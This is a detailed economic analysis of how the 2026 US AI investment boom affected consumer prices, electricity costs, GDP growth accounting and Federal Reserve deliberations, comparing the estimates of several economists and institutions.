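Price changes were less uniform by the autumn. Computer prices rose at an annualised rate of 25% over the three months to October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). That is a little under 6% in three months, nearly all of it in August and September. In October computer prices rose by only 0.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Software and accessory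 prices fell by 1.5%. Smartphone prices rose by 1.4%, the most on record, although Apple also launched its iPhone Duo that month.

Car prices are a useful test of whether the increases are spreading, because cars contain many memory chips. Feltmate and Kim report that General Motors' finance chief warned that a shortage of memory chips was raising production costs and would eventually raise car prices. But new vehicles cost only 0.7% more in October than a year earlier.

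### Electricity and the PJM capacity auction

US household electricity prices rose 6.7% in the year to December 2025, while overall inflation was 2.7%. The increases then slowed. In BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026), monthly electricity price changes add up to 2.7% from March to October, with 2.1 percentage points of that in April and only about 0.6 in the next six months.

Data centres' effect on power bills is clearest at PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM needs enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so it pays owners in advance to promise that their plants will be available. Owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve. Every plant it accepts receives the price of the last offer accepted.

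Under this design, a small shortage can make the total bill much larger. Suppose PJM needs 100 units of capacity and can buy exactly 100 at $30 each, while any more would cost $300 each. It pays $3,000. If data centres raise the requirement to 105 units, PJM pays $300 for each of them, or $31,500 in total.

The actual auction price rose almost as sharply, from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year. It then reached a cap of about $330 in the auctions for each of the next two years. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction for the year starting in June 2025 without data-centre demand and got a total bill of $5.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion. It therefore attributed $9.3 billion, or 63% of the bill, to data centres.

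The 63% is a share of PJM's capacity costs, which are only part of a household's power bill. Americans spend roughly $550 billion a year on electricity, so $9.3 billion would raise the national average price by about 1.7%, a quarter of the 2025 increase. The true figure could be lower, because the monitor also attributed large sums to PJM's stricter ratings of plant reliability, and these effects overlap. It could also be higher, because data centres raise fuel and grid costs too, and there are data centres outside PJM.

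For the year from June 2026, the monitor attributed $7.3 billion of capacity costs to data centres, less than the year before. High capacity prices thus kept bills high without adding to inflation again, which fits the small rise in electricity prices after April. Electricity prices would jump again only if the cap rose or other costs grew.

Research on earlier years found almost the opposite. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, state electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster. Power lines cost about the same to maintain however much electricity they carry, so new customers reduce each customer's share of that cost. The study's data end before PJM's capacity price jumped. New demand can lower the average bill while a grid has spare plants and lines, then raise it quickly once that spare capacity is gone.

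### Construction

Electrical equipment had become much more expensive by 2025, but AI caused only some of the increase. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that a power transformer cost 77% more than in 2019. Most of that rise came before the AI boom, when steel prices soared after the pandemic and utilities were replacing old equipment. Demand for gas turbines is more closely linked to data centres. NextEra Energy's chief executive said in 2025 that the cost of building a gas-fired plant had roughly tripled in three years, to $2,400 per kilowatt. NextEra is the largest US builder of wind and solar farms, so it had some reason to stress the cost of gas plants.

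Data-centre construction raised pay sharply for workers on those sites but, at least early in the boom, had little effect on wages nationally. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that construction workers who moved to data-centre sites often earned 25% to 30% more than before. But median pay for all US electricians rose only about 1% between May 2023 and May 2024, to $62,350.

Consumers do not buy transformers or turbines, so these have no direct weight in consumer price indices. Their prices affect households gradually, through power bills. Electricians' wages matter more directly, but there are only about 800,000 electricians in the United States. A 10% raise for all of them would cost around $5 billion, or 0.02% of consumer spending. Higher pay for electricians can't cause noticeable inflation unless it leads to higher pay in other jobs.

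### How much this adds to consumer prices

The table multiplies each price rise by the item's weight in the CPI and by the share of the rise attributed to AI. That share is an estimated quarter for electricity and, on a generous assumption, the whole increase for computers and software.

| Item | Weight in CPI | Price rise | Share due to AI | Added to CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 0.322% | 8.6%, December to July | All | 0.03 points |
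| Software and accessories | 0.030% | 20%, December to July | All | 0.01 points |
| Electricity | 2.513% | 6.7%, during 2025 | A quarter | 0.04 points |

These contributions add up to about 0.08 percentage points, though they cover different periods. Phones and related devices make up another 0.4% of the index. If higher memory costs had raised all their prices by 10%, the total would rise to 0.12 points. Consumer price inflation was 3.7% in September, so AI's direct contribution was small on this measure.

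The effect is several times larger in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% target. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in the Minneapolis Fed article *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, estimated it from a category that includes computers, software and video equipment and makes up 2.4% of core PCE. Prices in this category rose by 12.2% in the year to July, whereas they fell by 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019. Multiplying the difference of 18.7 percentage points by 2.4% gives 0.45 points, which Mehrotra and Waugh report as 0.4.

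This calculation assumes that without AI the prices would have kept falling by 6.5% a year, and that AI caused the whole reversal. BLS instead defines a category's contribution as how much lower inflation would have been if the category's prices had not changed, according to a footnote to *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). By that definition, the category added 2.4% of 12.2%, or 0.29 points. The larger figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if computers would otherwise have kept getting cheaper, which seems likely. But the 6.5% rate is a guess based on a period that ended seven years ago.

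### A problem with software prices

The gap between the two indices comes mainly from their weights. Computers, software and accessories make up 0.34% of the CPI but 1.6% of the PCE index, according to Feltmate and Kim. PIMCO's *US Inflation Measures Tell Two Different Stories* also attributes much of the 2026 divergence to technology's greater weight in the PCE index. The two indices cover different kinds of spending, so a larger weight is not in itself an error, but the PCE index also applied that weight to a price that did not properly correspond to it.

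In May a Federal Reserve staff note (2026) explained the problem. The PCE category "computer software and accessories" contains no physical accessories. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the index, measured the category's prices with the CPI series of the same name, which includes flash drives and blank media. When a memory shortage made flash drives more expensive, the PCE index rose as if much of the software Americans bought had also become more expensive.

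Software accounts for most of the measured effect on inflation. Feltmate and Kim calculated that core PCE prices rose at an annualised rate of 3.5% over the six months to June. Software and accessories contributed 0.5 percentage points of this, and computers, tablets and peripherals contributed 0.1.

BEA switched to a new composite price index on 30 September, having said in *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) that it would better reflect what the category contains. The composite keeps the CPI series but adds producer prices for game software and web hosting, according to a later BEA notice (2026). Axios reported in *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) that analysts expected this change and two unrelated ones, to the price measures for legal services and investment advice, to lower core PCE inflation by about 0.2 points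 in total. If the software change accounted for the whole reduction, Mehrotra and Waugh's 0.45 points would fall to about 0.25.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that the US figure is unusual. Memory is expensive everywhere, but Peters estimated that the categories it directly affects would add only 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points to inflation at their peak in the euro area, Britain, Canada and other rich economies. The average was about 0.05 points, close to the 0.04 points for computers, software and accessories in the CPI calculation.

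### Comparing the published estimates

| Estimate | What it measures | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July | Core PCE over 12 months | Over 0.2 points, rising to 0.5 by year-end |
| Mehrotra and Waugh, August | Core PCE in the year to July | 0.4 points |
| Feltmate and Kim, September | Core PCE, annualised quarterly rate | 0.8 points in the first quarter, 0.7 in the second |
| Calculation above | CPI, computers, software and electricity | About 0.1 points |

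Feltmate and Kim's figures look much larger because they are annualised. An annualised contribution of 0.8 points means AI added about 0.2 points during the quarter. Over the first half of 2026 it therefore added a little under 0.4 points, which almost matches Mehrotra and Waugh's figure for the full year to July. The two estimates agree because, by this measure, AI added little in late 2025.

Peters expected the CPI for software and accessories to peak at about 30% above its year-earlier level in November, adding 0.36 points to core PCE inflation. That forecast now looks too high, because the index fell in both August and October and BEA has since reduced the index's effect on the PCE measure. Peters attributed another 0.08 points to electricity, reportedly also as part of core inflation. Core inflation excludes household power bills, so those 0.08 points belong in the overall rate.

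The rest of Peters' estimate comes from software companies that charge more because they have added AI features. Microsoft, for example, raised the price of its consumer Microsoft 365 subscription in January 2025 when it added the Copilot assistant. Such increases have little to do with scarce resources, and a customer who values Copilot may even be getting more for the money.

All the estimates in the table except the CPI calculation predate the change of method. After correcting for that, a reasonable estimate of AI's direct effect in 2026 is about 0.1 points on the CPI and 0.2 to 0.4 points on core PCE. Bonds financed only about a third of the hyperscalers' capex. If bond-funded spending caused the same share of the price increases, it added about 0.03 points to the CPI and around 0.1 to core PCE.

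### Separating AI from oil and tariffs

Oil had a much larger effect on the prices households paid. Gasoline cost 37.4% more in October than a year earlier, mostly because of the war with Iran. It made up about 3.1% of the CPI before that increase, so it added roughly 1.1 percentage points to inflation, more than ten times AI's direct contribution in the table. BLS could not publish an overall 12-month inflation rate for October because the October 2025 government shutdown had stopped it from collecting most prices. For September, it reported that energy prices were 20.4% higher than a year earlier and core inflation was 2.6%.

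The war's effect on prices is fairly easy to separate from AI's because higher energy costs had not spread far into other prices. Feltmate and Kim found that, apart from fuel, only airfares had clearly risen, by 7% to 11% since February. In August, Axios also saw little evidence that energy costs were pushing up core prices. Oil generates less than 1% of US electricity, so the war explains little of the increase in power bills.

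The effect of tariffs is harder to separate from that of AI because both raise the prices of imported goods. Mehrotra and Waugh calculated how much each category's prices should have risen if companies had passed on the full cost of tariffs, then checked whether the categories with the largest predicted increases had the most unusual inflation. The two were almost unrelated in December 2025 but clearly related by July, because of heavily taxed goods such as clothes. Leaving out computers and similar equipment, which had largely escaped tariffs, they estimated that tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core PCE inflation, about as much as AI.

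Mehrotra and Waugh cite another Fed study that put the tariff effect higher, at 0.8 points in February. They calculate that core goods of all kinds were adding just over 0.7 points more to core PCE inflation than before the pandemic. If tariffs did add 0.8 points, they would account for that entire excess, leaving none to attribute to AI. But computers had some of the most unusual price increases and were subject to low tariffs, so AI is a much more convincing explanation for that category.

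Feltmate and Kim thought the tariff effect was already fading, since prices of many of the goods most exposed to tariffs had risen more slowly or fallen over three months. This does not necessarily contradict Mehrotra and Waugh, because a 12-month rate still includes increases from the previous autumn. If the tariff effect fades while memory chips stay scarce, AI's share of goods inflation will grow, even if its contribution in percentage points does not.

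Core PCE inflation was 3.3% in July, 1.3 percentage points above the Fed's target. By Mehrotra and Waugh's figures, AI and tariffs together explain 0.6 to 0.8 points of the excess, or less after the change to software prices. Most of the rest must come from services such as housing and medical care, whose prices depend little on memory chips.

### Inflation that price data cannot trace

AI could also have raised the prices of services by increasing the incomes of electricians and other workers, but the index would record a more expensive restaurant meal without linking it to AI. So far there is more evidence against a broad effect on wages than for it. Feltmate and Kim wrote that wage growth was moderating and demand for labour had softened, and they saw no material spread of AI-related price increases beyond the goods directly affected.

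Gains in share prices are probably a larger omission. Under the earlier example's illustrative assumptions, the extra consumption that McKay attributed to these gains would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to inflation. That would be at least as much as AI's direct effect on the CPI, although AI was not the only reason share prices rose.

Price data also miss effects that slow inflation. If families cut back on restaurants and holidays to pay for a more expensive MacBook, restaurant and holiday prices rise more slowly, but the index doesn't show that memory chip prices were the reason.

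## What the national accounts show about AI's share of US growth

Wood estimated that AI capital spending supplied about 48% of US economic growth in the year to June 2026. His estimate includes spending on chips made abroad, and it doesn't measure how much growth would disappear without AI spending. Such a large share can therefore be consistent with AI's small effect on consumer prices.

### How Wood reached 48% and 67%

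A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If businesses spend 4% of GDP on computers and software, and that spending rises by 20% in a year, adjusted for inflation, it adds 0.8 percentage points to GDP growth. If the whole economy grew by 2%, that spending accounted for 40% of the growth.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Fed economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), calculates a category's contribution to GDP growth in a single quarter by multiplying its share of GDP in the previous quarter by four times its growth during the quarter. A category with a 4% share that grows by 5% in a quarter therefore contributes 0.8 points at an annual rate. The full formula also corrects for compounding, because growth of 0.5% a quarter comes to 2.015% a year rather than 2%. The correction is the category's share of the extra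 0.015 points, too small to matter here.

Jefferies seems to have used a cruder method. According to New Kerala (2026), it divided the rise in AI-related investment over the first three quarters of 2025, $193 billion after inflation, by the rise in real GDP and got 44%. Consumer spending supplied another 61% of growth. The two shares total 105% because other parts of GDP subtracted from growth.

Dividing inflation-adjusted dollars tends to exaggerate technology's share of growth, because real GDP values everything at 2017 prices and computers and software have since become cheaper relative to most other things. Harvard economist Jason Furman put information-processing equipment and software at 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). At the 19.8% growth rate Jefferies reported, that 4% adds 0.8 percentage points to GDP growth, or about a third of the 2.5% growth over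 those three quarters.

On 5 November, in a note mainly about gold, Wood estimated that AI contributed 1.39 of the 2.1 percentage points of US growth in the year to September, or about 67%, according to EconoTimes. If growth in the year to June was also around 2%, AI's contribution rose from about 1 point to 1.39 in a single quarter. Business spending on equipment did accelerate in the third quarter, growing at an annual rate of 21.8%, the fastest since 2020, according to Reuters' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

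Revisions to GDP have since reduced both shares. When Wood wrote in September, the latest official estimate, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), put second-quarter growth at 1.5%. BEA later raised it to 2.2%, which by itself would lower the 48% to about 44%. In late November it also raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, which would lower the 67% to about 60%. The actual reductions are probably a little smaller, because BEA also revised AI-related investment upwards.

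AI's contribution to growth in percentage points is more useful than its share of growth, which is most misleading when growth is weak. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Soto and colleagues estimated that AI-related spending added 0.75 points that quarter before subtracting imports. AI's share of growth was therefore about 375%, although 0.75 points is less than Wood's average for the year to September.

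### Which spending counts as AI

US statistics have no category for AI, so economists add up broader categories that include it. Jefferies used information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction. Only the last is plainly about data centres, and the San Francisco Fed (2026) put it at 1% of business investment. The ING economist James Knightley (2026) pointed out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that information-processing equipment also includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Even the narrower category of computers includes ordinary office machines.

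Wood also credited AI with all the growth in these categories, though businesses were buying more software every year long before ChatGPT. On the other hand, Jefferies' definition leaves out the power plants and grid equipment that data centres need. Soto and colleagues included power facilities, but that category also covers facilities that supply other customers.

Other economists get similar results when they count the same things. Knightley's broadest measure, which has nearly the same categories as Wood's, averaged 46.6% of growth over the four quarters to June. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo put AI's contribution to recent growth at about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Wood's figures are therefore reasonable as gross shares, which include equipment regardless of where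 it came from.

### Subtracting imported chips

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending by consumers, businesses, governments and foreign buyers, then subtracting imports, because some of that spending went to foreign goods. An imported server adds the same amount to investment and to imports, so it leaves GDP unchanged.

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $60, and GDP rises by $40. If GDP grew by $200 that year, the spending accounts for 50% of growth before subtracting imports and 20% after.

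The $60 figure is realistic. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and buildings and power one-third. Furman assumes that about 90% of computers and 10% of construction are imported. These figures imply about $63 of imports in every $100 spent on a campus.

Imports make up less of the spending in Wood's categories than of spending on a data centre, because Americans write most of the software that US businesses buy. When Knightley limited his measure to computers, software and data centres and subtracted net imports of computers and chips, AI's average share of growth fell to 37%. He then allowed for spending unrelated to AI and settled on about a third.

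Soto and colleagues found a larger adjustment, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported their figures. In the last quarter of 2025, imports reduced AI's contribution from 0.75 percentage points to 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, they reduced it from about 1.18 points to 0.73, about a third of that quarter's growth. The reduction varies so much because companies import servers in bursts.

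Estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 vary even more widely. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a consultancy, attributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune (2026). That is 12% of growth, compared with Jefferies' estimate of 44%.

| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, in New Kerala | First three quarters of 2025 | 44% of growth | – |
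| Pantheon, in Fortune | First three quarters of 2025 | – | 12% of growth (presumably after imports) |
| Wood, September | Year to June 2026 | 48% of growth | – |
| Knightley | Year to June 2026 | 46.6% of growth | 37% of growth, on narrower categories |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
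| Wood, November | Year to September 2026 | 1.39 points, or 67% | – |

Knightley probably subtracted too little for imports. He adjusted them for inflation with a price index for electronic components, which had surged along with chip prices. If that index rose faster than the price of complete servers, a $100 rise in server investment might be offset by only an $85 rise in imports. The calculation would then include $15 of US production that never took place.

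Soto and colleagues may have the same problem for a different reason. The accounts don't separate computers imported for businesses from those imported for households, so Soto and colleagues counted only part of the change in computer imports, based on capital goods' share of all US trade in capital and consumer goods. During a data-centre boom, businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers than that.

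A calculation based only on trade in computers can also err in the other direction. Part of the price of a server from Taiwan pays for chips that Nvidia designed in California. Nvidia's earnings from that work belong in US GDP, but the calculation can miss them.

### Furman's estimate of the net effect

Even a perfect import adjustment wouldn't show how large the economy would have been without AI, because without the boom, interest rates might have been lower and other companies might have built more. The economist Menzie Chinn calls such shares of growth a "mechanical decomposition" for this reason in his Econbrowser post *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*.

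In the earlier example, the data centre raised GDP by $40. If the extra demand pushed up interest rates, and home buyers and other companies spent $20 less on American goods as a result, GDP would be $20 higher than without the data centre. The data centre's gross share of growth would still be 50%, and its share after imports would still be 20%, but its net effect would be 10% of the year's growth.

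Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tried to estimate this net effect with FRB/US, a model the Fed's staff use for forecasting. He counted only the amount by which spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this excess had reached 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of it was imported, so imports offset about 1 percentage point of that.

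In the simulation, the Fed responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which restrains housing and other investment. Furman found that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. When he included the rise in AI companies' share prices, which lets shareholders spend more, the increase in GDP grew to 0.6% and the drop in unemployment to 0.3 points.

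Furman's 0.3% is the difference in the level of GDP after more than two years of extra investment, since the simulated boom starts in mid-2024. That means it can't be compared directly with Wood's 1.39 points. Spread over that time, the 0.3% adds about 0.13 points a year to growth. Even the 0.6% comes to less than 0.3 points a year if it built up over the same period. The rest of the gap comes from imports, Furman's exclusion of software and normal growth, and the Fed's response.

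The S&P Global economists Panday and Gruenwald also used a past trend, estimating that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% higher than if spending on data centres and related technology had followed its path from 2011 to 2022. Their estimate is for a date more than a year earlier than Furman's, and it is larger partly because they included software and research.

Furman's earlier work shows how much the two kinds of estimate can differ. In 2025 he calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. He added that the economy probably would still have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors.

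Furman acknowledges that the 2026 estimate is only one simulation, and it depends heavily on the import share. If only half the extra investment came from abroad, the domestic part would be twice as large. But based on the trade data, he thought the true share was, if anything, above 75%. He also left out any productivity gains, which would raise GDP without straining the economy's capacity.

### What this means for inflation

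Imported equipment puts little strain on American workers and factories. The earlier worked example assumed that each 1% of excess demand adds 0.2 points to inflation. At that rate, Furman's 0.3% would add about 0.06 points and the 0.6% about 0.12. These small effects would come on top of the direct increases in electricity and computer prices.

Wood's gross share is an even poorer guide to demand for scarce resources because it includes software. A company that hires programmers to write software adds to business investment but doesn't compete for transformers or electricians. Furman's narrower measure is closer to the data centres, chips and power that concerned Wood.

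Other construction has also fallen, leaving more workers available. Furman reports that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power, adjusted for costs, fell by 13% in a year. Factory construction fell by 22%. Knightley attributes some of the decline to the end of the government's semiconductor subsidies, so AI may not have displaced all of these projects.

Imports still affect what Americans pay. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios. Demand on that scale has helped raise memory chip prices worldwide. Higher chip prices are the clearest way AI has raised consumer prices so far, and Furman's estimate doesn't capture them.

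By November there were signs of stronger overall demand. Reuters reported that consumer spending had grown at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, and that core PCE inflation had reached 3.3% in October, the highest since November 2023. Christopher Rupkey of FWDBONDS, a research firm, thought ordinary demand was increasingly to blame for inflation. But high-income households did most of the extra spending, helped by rising share prices. If AI contributed to this demand, it probably did so more through the stock market than through data-centre construction.

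Economists disagree about the size of that stock-market effect. Knightley multiplied a $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets by 1.5 cents per dollar and got about $500 billion of extra spending. He spread this over the period since ChatGPT's release, which gave $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. Economists usually treat a rate like this 1.5 cents as extra spending every year, which would make the effect more than three times as large, although much of the $33 trillion had nothing to do with AI.

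### How much growth depends on AI spending

If AI investment had stopped rising, growth would have fallen from 2.1% to about 1.4%, based on Knightley's estimate that AI supplied a third of growth after subtracting imports. Wood's November figures imply a fall to 0.7%, but this overstates the effect because imports of chips and servers would have stopped rising too.

Furman's simulations show that growth depends even less on AI investment. If the extra investment levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the rate he expected by the end of 2026, its effect on GDP grows slowly to about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the data-centre boom ends and AI companies' share prices lose their gains, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, which Furman describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

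Capital Economics, a consultancy, also expected a retreat in AI investment to slow US growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services stayed firm. It considered Taiwan and Korea more exposed because they make much of the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Knightley told Reuters that weaker technology investment "wouldn't be a disaster" because the United States would also import less.

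A financial panic could do more damage than these estimates suggest. In *The AI Paradox*, a monthly review from the bank Rothschild & Co, Marc-Antoine Collard (2026) warned that if AI's returns disappointed, lenders could suddenly become cautious and turn the boom into a long downturn. A simulation that simply reverses the boom may leave out the defaults and forced sales that often follow a boom.

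An AI slump is most likely to slow the wider economy through share prices. In August, Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) that flat real household wealth in 2026 would take about two-thirds of a percentage point off GDP growth. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat. By 25 November, after a sell-off led by AI companies, the index was on track for its worst November since 2008.

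## What central banks, international bodies and other analysts said

No analyst appears to have responded publicly to Wood's September note. Free Press Journal and 5paisa summarised it without quoting anyone who agreed or disagreed. Yardeni's argument that AI bonds were crowding out Treasuries came out ten days before the note, and MSCI's opposing argument on about the same day, so neither was a reply. In July, FT Alphaville had called Wood's outlook "a sum of all fears in one simple, easily ignorable package", but that outlook was about defaults and wasted investment rather than inflation.

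Officials and analysts have said much more about whether AI spending raises prices than about Wood's warning. Their silence on Wood isn't evidence for or against him, as his main idea was already familiar. According to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026), many Fed officials had said in June that demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity.

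### Warsh's change of emphasis

Before Kevin Warsh became Fed chair in May 2026, he argued that AI would allow lower interest rates. His model was Alan Greenspan's decision not to raise rates in the 1990s. In remarks quoted in Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*, Warsh said that decision had led to a stronger economy and more stable prices.

The economist Michael Pearce objected in the same article that the productivity boom had justified holding off on rate rises, not cutting rates until they stimulated the economy. The Fed's policy rate in the 1990s was about 5%, two or three percentage points above inflation. In August 2026 the policy rate was 3.50–3.75% and PCE inflation was 3.7%, so the two were about equal. The policy rate would have had to be about 6% to be as far above inflation as it was under Greenspan.

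By then Warsh was putting inflation first. In his speech *In Our Time*, given at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference on 28 August, Warsh (2026) said that "ever-expanding pools of capital are pouring into AI-related infrastructure". He attributed more than half of the year's growth in business investment to AI. He also said that times had changed since the years around 2008, when many economists thought the world had more savings than good projects to spend them on. This was the closest he came to Wood's claim about capital. He didn't blame AI for inflation or for high Treasury yields, and he said that the work of a new Fed task force on AI and productivity would not affect current decisions.

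Warsh's description of credit markets counts against Wood's claim about capital. Corporate bond spreads were near the low end of their historical range, banks were lending to companies on fairly easy terms, and Warsh said he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive. Capital was evidently not scarce for most large companies, although Warsh saw strain in housing and agriculture. The same description supports Wood's claim about prices, because AI spending adds more to inflation when easy credit lets everyone else keep spending too.

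Warsh also offered a rough test of whether inflation was general or confined to a few goods. Of the 199 categories in the PCE index, 54% had risen in price by more than 3% over the past year, compared with a usual 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. If he counted every category equally, that is about 43 more categories than normal. Chips, computers, software and electricity can directly account for only a handful of them.

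Inflation in August was therefore too broad for a shortage of AI equipment alone to explain. But it had been broad since before the data-centre boom, and the share had reached about 77% after the pandemic. AI may have slowed the return to normal by adding to demand across the economy, or it may have had little effect. Warsh's test can't distinguish between these possibilities. He placed responsibility for 65 months of high inflation "squarely with the central bank".

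Analysts disagreed about what the speech meant for interest rates. Some of those quoted by Trustnet, an investment news site, thought that a chair who saw AI mainly as a source of growth would be less likely to raise rates to offset AI spending. Richard Clarida, a former Fed vice chair who advises PIMCO, took the speech as a sign that the committee would discuss a rise in September in *Chairman Warsh’s Jackson Hole Speech Emphasizes Price Stability*. He turned out to be right, and the Fed raised its rate less than three weeks later.

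Other commentators thought Warsh had said too little about the near term. The central-banking think tank OMFIF wrote in *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026) that booming AI investment was adding to demand and would not help bring inflation down. The consultancy KPMG warned that the productivity gains might arrive only after the investment boom had added to demand. Both agree with Wood that the added demand comes before the productivity gains, though their reasoning does not depend on his argument about bonds.

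### How Fed officials came to worry about AI demand

Nineteen officials take part in the Fed's interest-rate meetings, and twelve of them vote. The published minutes use words such as "several" and "many" to indicate how many officials held a view, but don't name them.

In January, some Fed officials hoped that an AI productivity boom would lower inflation, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. Others worried about high asset prices and "opaque private markets", a concern about a crash rather than consumer prices. By June, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026), one large group worried about continuing price pressure from the AI build-out, while another was more confident that cheaper energy would bring inflation down.

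The Fed's July discussion addressed Wood's claim about prices most directly. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), several officials thought AI had so far affected only a few categories of consumer prices. Several others thought it was already raising prices more broadly by adding to total demand, or soon would. A few said it was too early to know whether AI would mainly change relative prices or cause broader and more persistent inflation. Wood took the second view in his September note.

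The Fed's staff economists attributed most of the increase in core goods inflation over the past year to tariffs and AI. They still expected total inflation to fall to about 2% in 2028 as the effects of tariffs and the war faded, even though AI investment would help the economy grow slightly faster than its capacity in 2027. Their central forecast implies that AI's effect on inflation would be small or temporary, but they thought inflation was more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall below it.

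Officials had also heard of strong demand and notable pay increases for electricians, machinists and engineers. Across the economy, however, average hourly earnings had grown by 3.5% in a year, 0.4 percentage points less than the year before. A rise in the relative price of certain skills would produce this pattern. But Warsh pointed out in August that wage growth has long been a poor guide to future inflation, so moderate pay rises don't rule out a broader effect.

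The Fed voted unanimously on 16 September to raise its policy rate to 3.75–4.00%, but officials had different reasons. Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026) reports that some wanted to stop higher energy costs from spreading to other prices, while a more hawkish group feared inflation driven by demand. A couple of officials thought the neutral interest rate had risen and wanted the policy rate to keep up with it. An AI boom could explain such an increase, but so could government deficits.

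The closest official support for Wood's claim about capital is in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026). The manager of the Fed's market operations told the committee that two- to ten-year Treasury yields had risen about 35 basis points since the July meeting. Part of the rise reflected strong economic data and expectations of a higher policy rate. Market commentators also blamed the Middle East, uncertainty about the Treasury's buybacks, and competition for capital from companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure.

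The manager was reporting what investors said and did not estimate how much AI borrowing had contributed. Two-year yields also rose about as much as ten-year yields, which looks more like a change in expected Fed policy than a glut of long-term bonds. But the manager attributed the wide spreads on hyperscalers' bonds to the companies selling so many of them at such long maturities. That supports Wood's view that the companies were straining investors' capacity for long-term debt, which is a different problem from worries about repayment.

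### The October meeting

In October the committee left the rate unchanged. Rogers reports in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (2026) that the decision was "a close call". Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another rise.

By then more officials were talking about AI. *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the minutes, in which many participants saw AI demand straining supply and raising consumer prices for technology products. Several said the pressure on prices was spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction". This is the strongest official support for Wood's claim about prices, but only several of the nineteen officials went as far as he had.

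According to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026), an Associated Press report, a "vast majority" of the committee feared that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and the AI build-out faded. In November, Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, suggested another cause, saying that businesses had become more willing to pass on their costs and believed customers would accept price increases of about 3%. Either an AI boom or five years of inflation above the target could encourage that attitude.

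Waller wanted the Fed to act more aggressively. The Associated Press reported that he supported a half-point rise in December, but Lichtenberg reported that he was leaning towards a quarter point and would consider a half-point if inflation ran high. In mid-November traders put the odds of a quarter-point rise at about 96%.

ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) reports that the same minutes also show officials saw risks to financial stability in the rapid growth of AI companies' debt and in how opaque the financing was.

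### Whether higher interest rates can restrain AI spending

According to Lichtenberg, Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, said AI demand, like oil prices, was "largely beyond the Fed's reach". Donovan argued that the Fed could offset the two only by pushing the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates close to recession. In *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*, EY likewise expected higher rates to strain sectors that were already struggling and to do little to slow AI investment, beyond making a fall in the stock market more likely.

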